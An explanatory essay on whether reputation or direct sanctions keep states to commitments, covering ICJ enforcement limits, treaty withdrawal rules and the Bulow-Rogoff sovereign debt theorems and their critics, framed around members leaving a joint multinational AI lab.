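# Reputation versus direct sanctions in enforcing state commitments, and what they imply for leaving a joint AI lab

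## What can hold a state to its promise when no court can enforce it?

States make promises to one another and to their lenders, such as to repay a loan, keep a tariff low, give up a weapon or pay into a common fund. Inside a country, a judge can call on bailiffs and police to enforce a contract, but no comparable authority stands above states. Scholars point mainly to reputation and direct sanctions to explain why states keep their promises anyway. A state's reputation is what others believe about how it will behave, based on its past conduct. A direct sanction is a penalty that others deliberately impose on a state for breaking a commitment, such as a trade barrier, an asset seizure or the use of force. Economists have argued most about the two in the case of government debt. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff concluded in 1989 that reputation alone cannot sustain lending.

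Anyone setting up a joint AI lab, a project that several governments fund and govern together to develop the most capable AI systems, faces the same problem. A member government might leave once it had learned enough from the shared work to continue alone. No court could order it back, so something else would have to make staying the better choice.

### The limits of the International Court of Justice

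The International Court of Justice, the obvious candidate for an enforcer, can hear a dispute between states only if they consent. It is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, and its judgments bind the parties and cannot be appealed. The International Court of Justice describes three ways of consenting. Two states can agree to submit a particular dispute. They can sign a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, as over 300 treaties do. Or a state can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction in disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration.

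Lawyers call this last route compulsory jurisdiction, although states choose whether to accept it and can attach reservations. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 states with such declarations, fewer than 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and 58 of the 74 had attached at least one substantive reservation. Iceland has since become the seventy-fifth (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force.

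A government can write a reservation to exclude a dispute it expects. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over its fishery conservation measures in part of the north-west Atlantic, two days before a contested law on the subject took effect. The following March, Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, but the Court found that the reservation denied it jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether the boarding was lawful. Since 2023 Canada has also required six months' written notice before another state sues it under the declaration, while keeping the right to amend or end the declaration at once. Penny concludes that Canada now appears to control whether any state can bring such a case against it.

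Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the International Court of Justice's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures "if it deems necessary". Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council acts under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, or under one paragraph on regional arrangements. Article 94 falls under neither, so on a plain reading, a permanent member that has lost in court may veto enforcement of the judgment against it.

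As of 2024, the Council had never used this power (Harvard Law School, 2024), and Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, think it most likely never will. Security Council Report (2026), a New York organisation that follows the Council's work, expects the veto to last in its current form for the foreseeable future.

### Nicaragua v. United States

The standard example began on 9 April 1984, when Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over military and paramilitary activities against it. The United States had expected the case. Three days earlier, according to *Nicaragua v. United States in the International Court of Justice*, a law review comment, it had told the UN Secretary-General that its 1946 declaration of consent to the court's jurisdiction would not apply to disputes with any Central American state. The court still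 ruled in November 1984 that it had jurisdiction, and in January 1985 the United States announced that it would take no further part.

On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected the American argument of collective self-defence and found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, intervened in its affairs and interrupted peaceful maritime commerce. The Court's overview of the case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, records that the judges ordered the United States to stop and to make reparation, in an amount they would set if the two sides could not agree.

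Nicaragua then took the route the Charter provides and asked the Security Council for an emergency meeting under Article 94 (Astorga, 1986, *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*). The resulting draft resolution called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment (Security Council Report, *S/18428*). On 28 October, eleven members voted for the draft, three abstained and the United States vetoed it. The United States had vetoed an earlier draft on a Nicaraguan complaint on 31 July, with the same vote count (United Nations, *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1986*).

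No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. Its resolution of 3 November, *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), urgently called for compliance. Nicaragua filed its claim for reparation in March 1988, again without an American reply. In September 1991 it told the Court that it did not wish to continue the case, and the judges never set an amount.

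This is close to the worst case for enforcement, since the losing state could veto the remedy itself. A smaller state would need a permanent member to cast the veto for it. Garay and colleagues nonetheless describe compliance with the Court's judgments as still strong, though under growing pressure. This may be partly because the Court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, so a government that expects to defy a ruling can often avoid being sued. But the Council has never forced a state to obey a judgment, so governments that obey against their immediate interest must have some other reason.

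### Breaking a treaty and leaving one

In October 1985, while the case was still running, the United States gave notice that it was ending its 1946 declaration. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that few countries had followed the American example of 1946 and that some, including France, had since ended their participation. Ending the declaration on notice was a withdrawal, which formally releases a state from the obligation in future, whereas defying the 1986 judgment was a breach, which means breaking a rule while still bound by it.

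The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for leaving a treaty. Article 54 covers the simple cases. A party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, which often requires little more than notice and a waiting period.

Under Article 56, if a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the presumption is that no party may leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

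The remaining route, Article 62, is the narrowest. A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. It may not do so if its own breach caused the change. It must also notify the other parties and give its reasons. If one of them objects and twelve months pass without a solution, either side can start a conciliation procedure, but the conciliators' report is not binding, so a dispute about the right to leave can end without a ruling.

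In practice, leaving is easier than these rules suggest. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, political scientists writing in Good Authority in 2026, know of no case in which an international organisation refused to let a member leave, even when its founding treaty had no provision for withdrawal.

States can enforce a treaty against a member that breaks it in ways they cannot against one that leaves lawfully. After a material breach, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows the other parties to suspend or end the treaty if they are unanimous, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the offender on its own. In *Exiting Treaties*, the main legal study of withdrawal, Helfer (2005) points out that a state which leaves by the rules cannot be called before the treaty's tribunal for ceasing to perform, and that the remaining members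 have no right to respond with non-performance of their own. If they punish it in ways the treaty forbids, they may be in breach themselves. The state that left is still answerable for what it did before its withdrawal took effect.

One possible source of a penalty for lawful withdrawal is the treaty itself. The 2004 American model investment treaty, which Helfer cites, cannot be terminated in its first ten years and protects existing investments for ten years after termination. Without these terms, a government could let foreigners build factories, leave the treaty and then seize the factories without breaking any promise. Drafters could go further and add a penalty for leaving, which *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, mentions in passing. Many founders prefer a free exit because, the paper argues, weak states that expect to be outvoted ask for one as insurance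 before they will join.

The other source is other states, which may freely choose to trade, lend or share less with a government that has withdrawn.

### What a state loses by leaving

A state that leaves can lose the benefits of the relationship and the trust of others, and it can face direct sanctions from other states. These consequences arise in different ways, and each can be large or small regardless of the others.

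A state that leaves a treaty loses some benefits without anyone deciding to punish it. It no longer sends delegates to meetings, appoints people to monitoring bodies or votes on changes to the rules. How much it loses depends on whether the remaining members can exclude it from the treaty's benefits. If the treaty cleans the air or keeps the peace, a former member may still benefit without contributing. A state can also keep some benefits it received before leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a country build a civilian nuclear programme with technical help from other members, then withdraw at 90 days' notice and keep the facilities.

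A state that breaks its word may lose the trust of other governments, which may then refuse new agreements with it or ask for more security before they sign. Scholars disagree about whether lawful withdrawal has this effect. Daßler and colleagues hold that legal exit leaves a state's reputation for compliance unharmed. Helfer agrees that the harm is often small, since a state that announces its departure and follows the procedure has kept to the rules when it might have cheated in secret, but he makes two exceptions. Quitting a whole organisation, or a broad package of obligations, may do more lasting damage than breaking one specific commitment. And a state that takes its partners' contributions and leaves before making its own gets little credit for having given notice. Helfer's account seems better, because partners care about whether a government will still be there when its turn comes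 to contribute, as well as whether it acts legally.

Unlike both of these, direct sanctions require a state to choose to impose them and bear the expense. Other states may cut off aid, restrict trade or threaten to end cooperation in an unrelated field. Each would rather another state did it, and once the target has left lawfully, no treaty procedure settles who should act or how severely. The expected penalty is therefore the size of the threatened sanctions multiplied by the chance that any state imposes them.

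### The staying condition

When no outside body can enforce an agreement, it lasts only as long as each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when every party has this preference. A party may dislike the agreement and still keep it because, all consequences considered, it would be worse off without it.

A simple inequality puts the costs together. Let B be the value to a state of staying in the agreement. Let V be its outside option, the best it can do after it breaks the commitment or leaves, counting everything it can take with it. R is its reputational loss, S the cost of the sanctions that others might impose, and q the chance that they do impose them. The state stays if

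V − B ≤ R + qS

The left side is what the state gains by leaving, before any penalty. It already accounts for lost benefits, which are included in B but not in V, so counting them again under R would overstate what the state loses by leaving. The right side is the penalty the state should expect.

Suppose B = 100, V = 130, R = 10 and S = 50, in whatever unit the government uses to compare its options, and q = 0.5. The state gains 130 − 100 = 30 by leaving, but the expected penalty is 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 35, so it stays. Without sanctions, the penalty is only the reputational loss of 10, which is less than the gain of 30, so the state leaves.

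The margin is thin. With the other figures unchanged, the state stays only if it thinks the chance of sanctions is at least 0.4, so it would leave if it put that chance at one in three. Without any sanctions, the reputational loss would have to be three times as large to keep it in. The members could also make staying more attractive. If they raised B to 120, the reputational loss of 10 would be just enough to keep the state in without sanctions.

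The formula treats R, S and q as fixed, but they depend on how the state leaves. A withdrawal that follows the rules will usually mean a smaller R than a breach, and also a smaller q, because the other parties lose their legal ground for retaliating. V can change too, particularly when a state learns things as a member that it can use elsewhere. In the example, the state leaves as soon as V passes 135, even if every government meant its promise when it signed.

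## Why did Bulow and Rogoff conclude that reputation alone cannot sustain lending?

In the staying condition, R is what a state loses when others stop trusting it. The figure for R in the worked example was an assumption, but economists who study government debt have tried to derive one. Debt suits this purpose because a lender's trust has a definite use, letting a country spend more than it earns in a bad year. If a default ends that trust, R is what the country loses by never borrowing again. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that this loss can never be large enough to make a government repay.

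### Repaying in order to borrow again

Bulow and Rogoff attacked the view that the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz set out in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (1981). Eaton and Gersovitz were writing during a lending boom. The long-term debt that 96 developing countries owed to private creditors had grown from $32 billion in 1972 to $161 billion in 1978, and it was not obvious why the banks expected to be repaid. Courts in the lenders' countries often refused to hear suits against foreign governments, and a creditor who won still had to find something to seize. The United States had stopped using force to collect private debts by the 1930s. Lenders could still refuse to lend again, and Eaton and Gersovitz counted this among the most important penalties available to them.

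Their argument starts from a country whose income alternates between high and low, say 60 in good years and 39 in bad years. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the country borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in the next good year, which leaves it 49 to spend every year. If it kept the 11 and nobody ever lent to it again, it would spend 60 in good years and 39 in bad ones. An extra unit of spending is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, so the government may well prefer a steady 49.

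The temptation to default grows with the size of the repayment, so lenders can work out the largest safe loan, which Eaton and Gersovitz call the credit ceiling. If the government in the example has logarithmic utility (a common way to model the falling value of extra spending) and discounts the future at the interest rate, it would repay a loan of up to about 11, so a loan of 10 is safe.

Several predictions follow from this account. The ceiling rises with the variability of income, because a country with bigger swings has more to lose. If the swings are unpredictable, though, a run of bad years can also push it into default. A fast-growing country may get less credit, since it does not expect to need loans later. A country that plans to borrow only once should get nothing. Lenders also cannot deter default by charging defaulters a higher interest rate, because a government that does not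 intend to repay has no reason to care about the rate.

Eaton and Gersovitz also saw that a country can get through a bad year without borrowing, by holding reserves, buying foreign assets, or building irrigation dams to guard against crop failure. They still thought losing access to loans would hurt, partly because creditors might confiscate a defaulter's foreign assets. The government might then have to rely on gold and other reserves that earn no interest.

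### Default, then save

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, based their argument on that last point about confiscation. Confiscation is a legal sanction, so a theory that explains repayment by reputation alone cannot rely on it. Without confiscation, a government that has defaulted can save abroad like anyone else.

Suppose the country in the example refuses, in a good year, to pay the 11 it owes. It deposits 9.09 in a foreign bank and spends the other 1.91. At 10 per cent interest, the deposit grows to 10 by the following year, which is the amount the country used to borrow. In the next good year it owes nothing and deposits 9.09 again. It has the same 49 to spend in every bad year as before and 50.91 in every good year, even though nobody lends to it again.

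Someone who wants to rely on savings instead of credit ordinarily has to spend less for a while to build up the first deposit. A defaulter avoids this by depositing the money it just refused to repay.

Lenders cannot solve the problem by offering less. The deposit that replaces a loan costs the country about 17 per cent less than the repayment would, whatever the size of the loan, so the country always gains by defaulting. The credit ceiling therefore falls from about 11 to zero. Lenders who can work this out will not advance the first 10, and the country has to get through its first bad year on 39. It would be better off if it could bind itself to repay.

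### The model

The example has a regular cycle and an ordinary loan, but Bulow and Rogoff prove the result for a country whose output varies at random and for any payment schedule that it and its lenders might agree on.

Each year the country learns its output and divides it between consumption, investment and net exports. It can use the exports to pay lenders or to acquire assets abroad. Everyone can observe all of this. Bulow and Rogoff's only assumption about what the country wants is that it prefers having more to having less. They need no others because their proof, which economists call an arbitrage argument, shows that a defaulter can match its old spending in every year and have something left over.

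The country can sign two kinds of contract. A reputation contract is an understanding about what the country will pay in every possible situation. The payment, P, is negative in years when the country receives money. If the country breaks this contract, the only penalty is that no lender will ever sign another reputation contract with it. A cash-in-advance contract is an insurance or savings contract in which the country pays an amount A this year and receives G next year. G may depend on events, such as the size of the harvest, but can never be negative, so nobody has to trust the country to pay. Foreign investors will accept any such contract that gives them the market return, which means that the expected value of G must be (1 + r)A, where r is the interest rate.

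The proof uses three more quantities:

- W is the present value of the country's expected output y, counting the current year and all later ones. Present value means that each future amount is discounted at the interest rate.
- D is the present value of the payments P that the country is expected to make under the reputation contract, again starting with the current year. This is its debt.
- k is the smallest number for which D never exceeds kW, whatever happens. It lies between 0 and 1, since lenders cannot expect to receive more than everything the country will ever produce.

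In the example, W is 550 in a good year and 539 in a bad one. D is 11 in a good year. In a bad year D is 0, because the country is about to receive a loan of 10, which is worth as much as the payments that will follow. The debt is therefore never more than 11/550 of W, so k = 0.02.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 is that a country can never owe lenders anything on the strength of its reputation alone. The proof assumes that it can, then finds a moment when the country would do better to default.

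Because k is the smallest number that works, the debt D must at some point reach kW or come arbitrarily close to it. k(W − y) is smaller than kW by k times the current year's output, y. So as long as output is not vanishingly small relative to W, D must exceed k(W − y) at some date. In the example this happens in every good year, when the debt is 11 and k(W − y) is 0.02 × (550 − 60) = 9.8.

At that date the country stops paying its lenders and deposits

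A = P + k(W − y) − D

in a cash-in-advance contract. It does the same every year from then on, using that year's figures. Each contract pays out one year later, and the payout, also worked out from the figures of the year in which it arrives, is

G = kW − D

Investors will accept these contracts because their expected return is the market return. To see this, write A as k(W − y) − (D − P), where W − y is the value of all output after this year and D − P is the value of all payments after this year. With a year's interest, these two amounts become, on average, next year's W and D, so the expected payout is (1 + r)A.

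The country also never owes anything under them, because D is at most kW by the definition of k, so G cannot be negative.

It remains to show that the country pays less than before. In the year of the default it hands over A instead of P, and so saves

P − A = D − k(W − y)

which is above zero, since the country chose the date for that reason. In each later year it collects G and deposits A. Its net payment is

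A − G = P − ky

so it saves ky compared with the old contract. A country that can pay less in every year will default, and lenders who know this will not sign the contract in the first place. The only way out is for k to be zero, and then D cannot be above zero.

The present value of the later savings is k(W − y), and adding the first year's saving gives a total of exactly D. The country therefore gains the full value of the debt, as if its lenders had cancelled it.

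In the example, the formula gives a deposit of 9.8 in each good year, which grows to 10.78 in the bad year, 0.78 more than the old loan. The deposit of 9.09 leaves all the gain in good years, and a deposit of 10 splits it evenly between good and bad years.

| What the country does | Spending in a good year | Spending in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither borrows nor saves | 60 | 39 |
| Borrows 10 and repays 11 | 49 | 49 |
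| Defaults, then deposits 9.09 in good years | 50.91 | 49 |
| Defaults, then deposits 9.8 in good years | 50.20 | 49.78 |
| Defaults, then deposits 10 in good years | 50 | 50 |

The extra spending in each of the last three rows has a present value of 11. In the last row, the country does as well as it would if lenders had forgiven the 11 and kept lending to it. Losing access to credit does it no harm, so R is zero in the staying condition.

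Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis (2017), in *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks*, reach the result in a way that is easier to picture. Suppose there is no uncertainty and the debt in every future year is discounted to today's money. Lenders never let the debt exceed the value of the country's remaining output, and the discounted value of that output shrinks towards zero over time, so the discounted debt must reach a peak and then fall. The country defaults at the peak. From then on it needs only enough savings to cover the next, lower peak, and it can spend the difference. In the example, the debt is 11 in every good year, but the next 11 is two years away and is worth only 9.09 today, which is why the deposit is 9.09.

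So far, reputation has meant only a rule that lenders follow after a default. In *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1997), Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe ask whether the result also holds when reputation is a belief about what a government is like. They assume that bankers cannot tell an honest government, which would hate to break a contract, from a normal one that cares only about money. The government needs to borrow every other year for a project that pays off a year later, and bankers revise their opinion of it each time it repays or defaults. Cole and Kehoe call them "Swiss bankers" because they take deposits from any government regardless of its past. If the bankers start out thinking that honesty is very unlikely, the government can borrow almost nothing, even when the relationship will last a long time. Adding a second group of bankers in another country doesn't change this, because it doubles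 both what the government gains by defaulting and what it loses.

### Theorem 2: what penalties add

Now suppose that lenders can refuse new loans and also reduce the country's output in every year that it is in default, for instance by obstructing its trade. Theorem 2 is that the debt cannot exceed the present value of the penalties that lenders are expected to impose.

The proof repeats the earlier steps for the part of the debt that the penalties do not cover. If Z is the present value of the penalties, that part is D − Z, so the proof replaces D with D − Z and W with W − Z. If D − Z could be above zero, the country could again, at some date, default, suffer the penalty, make its deposit and still pay less than P. The debt therefore cannot exceed the present value of the penalties.

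A penalty of 1 a year has a present value of 11 at 10 per cent interest, which is just enough to support the loan of 10. As the last row of the table shows, a defaulter that deposits 10 can spend 50 every year before the penalty, and the penalty reduces this to the 49 it had when it was repaying. With a penalty of 0.5 a year, lenders could safely advance at most 5 in a bad year.

A good record would not raise either figure. This makes Theorem 2 stronger than the claim that reputation needs some help from sanctions, because in this model a reliable country can borrow no more than an unreliable one facing the same penalties. Bulow and Rogoff add that the true limit may be lower still, since a country can often bargain its creditors down.

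Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis (2014), in *Self-Enforcing Debt, Reputation, and the Role of Interest Rates*, accept the bound but question the conclusion that penalties alone support the debt. In their example, interest rates respond to countries' borrowing limits. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the debt does not shrink to zero with it, so they attribute part of the debt to the fear of losing credit.

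### Why it matters which penalty does the work

Bulow and Rogoff think it matters whether a defaulter loses access to credit because of its reputation or because of its creditors' legal rights, since a government can bargain over legal rights. It can offer creditors part of what it owes if they drop the rest of their claims, but it cannot bargain this way over what lenders in general believe.

The title of Bulow and Rogoff's paper, *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, refers to a policy dispute of the 1980s. Some people opposed debt relief for poor countries because they thought it would ruin the countries' reputation for repayment. Bulow and Rogoff reply that "debts which are forgiven will be forgotten." They argue that a country gains if it can persuade its creditors to forgive part of its debt, because it had no valuable reputation for repayment to lose.

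They also draw a testable prediction from the disagreement. If legal rights matter, lenders should insist on contracts that fall under courts in creditor countries, whereas if only reputation mattered, they would not care whether the courts were the borrower's or their own. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt*, a review of the field, note that governments typically issue international bonds in a major financial centre such as New York or London, under the law of that place. This fits the legal account, but it shows only that lenders see some value in those courts, since even a small advantage would be enough for them to prefer New York.

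Bulow and Rogoff also see a practical problem with the reputation account. The longer a defaulter would have to go without credit, the more it can safely borrow beforehand. So each potential lender would need to know how long all the others would wait before lending again, and there may be a great many lenders.

### What the argument assumes

The country has to be small enough that nothing it does affects the world interest rate. Investors must compete, so that a government that has fallen out with one bank can take its money to another. They must also keep their own contracts, which Bulow and Rogoff assume courts in the investors' countries will enforce. The country also needs somewhere safe to keep its savings. It could use bank accounts, treasury bills, shares, or a stock of gold or foreign currency, though a stock that earned no interest would be a poorer substitute for the loans.

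Most of the dispute has been about whether those savings are safe. In *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) attribute the difference between Bulow and Rogoff's result and earlier ones largely to this assumption. The earlier models had assumed, openly or tacitly, that a government could no longer save after defaulting.

According to Bulow and Rogoff, creditors' power to seize defaulters' assets abroad keeps countries from simply defaulting and switching to cash-in-advance contracts. Theorem 1 shows that lending would collapse in a hypothetical world without that power. Their companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, describes the assets that most developing countries then held abroad as trivial compared with what they owed, so creditors could not have recovered much by seizing them. The threat of seizure still matters because it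 stops a defaulter from building up new savings.

Bulow and Rogoff's argument assumes that a foreign court would make a bank honour its contract with a defaulting government, but would not let that government's unpaid creditors take the money. These assumptions are in some tension. Aguiar and Amador point out that a legal system strong enough to enforce the contract could also enforce the creditors' claims. This is a good reason to doubt that governments could ever have used Bulow and Rogoff's strategy on a large scale. But it does not support the theory that reputation works by itself, because a creditor who seizes a deposit is using a direct sanction.

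The proof also requires W to be finite, which rules out a country paying its old debts with new loans forever. Such a country would never have to make a net payment, so it would have no reason to default. In the simplest case, W is finite if the interest rate is higher than the growth rate of output. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, for example, W is 13.75 times the current year's output if output grows by 2 per cent a year, and infinite if it grows by 10 per cent or more. *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009) shows that whether reputation can support borrowing in such a model depends on how the interest rate compares with growth.

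### The limits that Bulow and Rogoff concede

In the published version of *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) say their result holds "under fairly general conditions". The working paper discusses several cases in which it might be weaker.

A country that may lose something by leaving a particular lender, such as a bank that knows its affairs well, would repay a debt up to the cost of moving its business elsewhere. Bulow and Rogoff doubt that this cost is large compared with what most developing countries owed.

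The argument is harder to apply if the country cannot insure itself after a default. Suppose its lenders informally accept less after a bad harvest. A cash-in-advance contract that replaced this arrangement would have to pay out more after a bad harvest, but it may be impossible to prove in court how bad the harvest was. Bulow and Rogoff reply that if many competing lenders can all observe an event, it is hard to see why a contract could not refer to it. They add that a country can hedge many of its risks in world markets, especially commodity prices, and that it needs no insurance against predictable seasonal swings.

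Bloise and colleagues show that the gap can matter. In their simplest example, a country produces either 0 or 2 each year with equal probability, and the only asset available pays it 1 when output is 0 and costs it 1 when output is 2. By holding this asset, the country can consume 1 every year. After a default it may no longer sign anything that could leave it owing money, so it must give up the asset and consume 0 or 2. If it dislikes that risk enough, it will repay to keep its insurance. The example is extreme, since the country has no bank account or bond in which to save, but Bloise and colleagues construct a second one in which saving is possible. Bulow and Rogoff concede that world markets may not cover every risk that a reputation contract could, but say that as long as the markets come close, reputation can support only a limited amount of debt.

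The result could also weaken if investors can see what a country produces but not what it invests. A default might then lead them to suspect that the country has let its factories run down. They would offer it worse terms on insurance, so default would carry a cost that the theorem leaves out. Bulow and Rogoff expect their reasoning to survive this problem but say that only further research can settle the matter. They are less worried about lenders who do not know a government's preferences, because the proof requires only that the government prefer more to less.

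Other economists had tried to defend the reputation account by assuming that a country can buy foreign investment goods with new loans but not with its own reserves. Bulow and Rogoff answer that if lenders can stop a country from spending its own money, they are interfering with its trade and no longer relying on reputation.

The concession that matters most outside finance is that a default might damage a country's general image, not just its standing with lenders. Bulow and Rogoff imagine countries that keep tariffs low only as long as everyone behaves well, and that would respond to a default with a trade war, as they would to a tariff increase. They accept that fear of the trade war could then make a government repay. They think Theorem 2 already covers this case, with the cost of the trade war as the penalty, so the country can borrow more if a trade war would hurt it more. They say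 they deny only that "a good reputation for repaying foreign loans" helps a small country to borrow, not that reputation has a role in international relations.

The bound in Theorem 2 may well hold here, but the penalty is less clearly a direct sanction. It is one if trading partners raise tariffs to punish the default. But if they withdraw from agreements because they no longer trust the government to keep its word, the government is harmed by the loss of its reputation, even though the lenders themselves cannot hurt it. For this reason, Cole and Kehoe reject Bulow and Rogoff's conclusion that lending must rest on direct sanctions, though they accept that a good reputation among lenders cannot support debt by itself.

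## When can reputation sustain a promise after all?

If reputation supports no lending, as Bulow and Rogoff's theorems imply, then sanctions must support all of it. But Cole and Kehoe, relying on the historical work of the economist William English, see little evidence that creditors in the twentieth century used sanctions large enough to do so. Since governments still borrow abroad, several economists have reexamined the assumptions behind the first theorem to see which of them makes a good reputation worthless.

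### When a default worries people other than lenders

In Theorem 1, only lenders react to a default. Cole and Kehoe add a second relationship, between the government and people who must put in effort or money before it pays them. For example, a foreign company drills an oil well, or a citizen opens a tortilla shop, and each trusts the government not to raise taxes once the money is spent. Cole and Kehoe call these people workers and the government's payments to them wages.

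Cole and Kehoe (1994), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, work out when this second relationship can support debt. Suppose that bankers stop lending and workers stop working, for good, as soon as the government breaks a contract with either group. A government that defaults on its bankers may then as well cheat its workers on the same day, since it will lose both groups anyway. It gains the repayment it owed, D, and the wage bill, w. From the next year on it loses the yearly surplus s that the workers' project would have brought in, which has a present value of s/r at interest rate r. It therefore keeps both promises if

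D + w ≤ s/r

The country in the earlier example owes 11 in each good year, at an interest rate of 10 per cent. If its wage bill is 4, it gains 15 by breaking both contracts, so it will keep them only if the workers' project brings in at least 1.5 a year. A more patient government has a lower r, so the same surplus supports more debt. A patient enough government can borrow as much as one that could bind itself by law.

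Since the government can still save after a default, everything it stands to lose is in the other relationship.

The figure s/r assumes that the surplus continues forever. If the second relationship has only temporary benefits, it supports no debt at all. Cole and Kehoe show this with two countries that pump oil from a shared pool. If both pump slowly, they recover all the oil, but if either pumps fast, some is lost. Suppose the loss is a tenth, and two barrels remain. Under the agreement, each country takes one. A country that pumps fast while its neighbour pumps slowly gets two-thirds of the 1.8 barrels they recover, which is 1.2. It has no later cooperation to lose, so it pumps fast, and so does its neighbour. Since both know that the agreement will collapse in the last round, neither has a reason to pump slowly in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.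 The oil agreement therefore collapses whether or not a government repays its debts, so the threat of losing it cannot make the government repay.

Cole and Kehoe also put building a single space station and protecting a fixed stock of intellectual property in this class. Debt belongs there too, because a country no longer needs its lenders once its debt has peaked in present value.

### Why workers would care about bankers

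So far, the workers punish a default only because the model assigns them that strategy. The model also has equilibria in which workers care only about wages, and in those no debt is possible. Cole and Kehoe similarly complain that Bulow and Rogoff's trade war story doesn't explain why a default should lead to higher tariffs.

They solve this by adding the same small doubt about a government's honesty that they used in their model of a single debt relationship. An honest government would now hate to break a contract with either group, so if a government breaks one, everyone learns that it is not honest and both groups leave.

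Very little doubt about a government's motives is enough for reputation to work. Suppose that each worker could earn 6 elsewhere and produces 10 for the government. The government can't profitably offer more than 10, so workers need to believe that it will pay with a probability of at least 60 per cent. Suppose also that they start out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that it is honest, and that the relationship will last 50 years. By Cole and Kehoe's formula, a government that cares only about money will still pay its workers for certain in the first 41 years, because looking honest is worth more to it than the wages it could keep. It starts to cheat only near the end. If the surplus from the workers' project is large enough, the government's debts are safe for almost as long. A long relationship can therefore survive having an end date if the benefits recur each year and people are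 not quite sure of each other's motives.

Whether reputation can sustain lending depends more on what kind of doubt workers have about the government than on how much they have. Cole and Kehoe also consider governments that are honest towards workers but not towards bankers. If workers think this type is common enough, they learn little from a default about whether their own wages will be paid. In the example, they would keep working as long as they still saw at least a 60 per cent chance, after the default, that the government was honest towards workers. The government would then lose nothing by defaulting, so bankers would not lend.

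Cole and Kehoe think the argument applies well beyond debt. A government might keep a fishing treaty with Canada that has become a bad bargain, because breaking it would make Canada wary in other matters and might even make Japan worry about a defence pact. The benefit of a defence pact is lasting, since an ally's help is worth something in every year when war is possible.

Cole and Kehoe's historical case is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalised. Investors moved their money out of the country faster, and in 1987 García announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe infer that his first actions had ruined his reputation for respecting property. But García revoked the oil contracts at about the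 same time as he limited debt payments, so investors may have been reacting to how he treated other investors and not to the default. The example shows that distrust can spread among people with similar property at risk, but not that it spreads from loans to alliances.

### When lenders cannot be trusted either

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a country that defaults puts its money in a foreign bank and relies on a court to make the bank return it. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, assume instead that nobody can force anyone else to pay, so the bank would keep a defaulter's deposit. They also assume that goods do not last from one year to the next, so a country cannot store a surplus at home.

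A new lender would refuse to lend to the defaulter, because it can foresee that the old lender will offer the country a better deal than repaying the new loan. Suppose the country in the example refuses to pay its old lender 11 in a good year. In the next bad year it asks a new lender for 10 and promises to repay 11 a year later. When that payment comes due, the old lender offers to restore the old arrangement in return for a smaller payment, such as 8. The country accepts, keeps the other 3 and never pays the new lender.

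Kletzer and Wright call this strategy cheating the cheater. They compare it with how the Maghribi traders, a medieval merchant community, punished one another. The strategy doesn't require solidarity among lenders. The newcomer stays away because it would lose money, and the old lender makes its offer because some payment is better than none.

The strategy also deals with a weakness in Eaton and Gersovitz's account. A threat never to lend again is hard to believe, because both sides could gain by resuming lending after a default. In Kletzer and Wright's model, lending stops only until the country makes a payment that gives the lender the whole gain from renewing the relationship. This hurts the country as much as permanent exclusion would, though the interruption may last only a year. If a lender fails to make a payment it owes, the country punishes it in the same way.

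For this to work, other lenders must know which lenders the country has cheated. Kletzer and Wright suggest that making this known is the main purpose of a loan contract that no court will enforce. Bankers announce large loans in published notices known as tombstones, from which competitors can learn who the existing lender is.

How much a country can borrow depends on its patience and its aversion to risk. Kletzer and Wright calculate this for a country whose output varies by about 4 per cent, the Latin American average in the 1980s. With fairly strong risk aversion (a coefficient of 4), some lending is possible if the country values a unit of benefit next year at more than 0.92 of a unit today. At 0.96 or above, loans can even out its spending completely. If the coefficient is 3, the two thresholds rise to 0.955 and 0.978. A government that may be out of office in two years would find it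 hard to be this patient.

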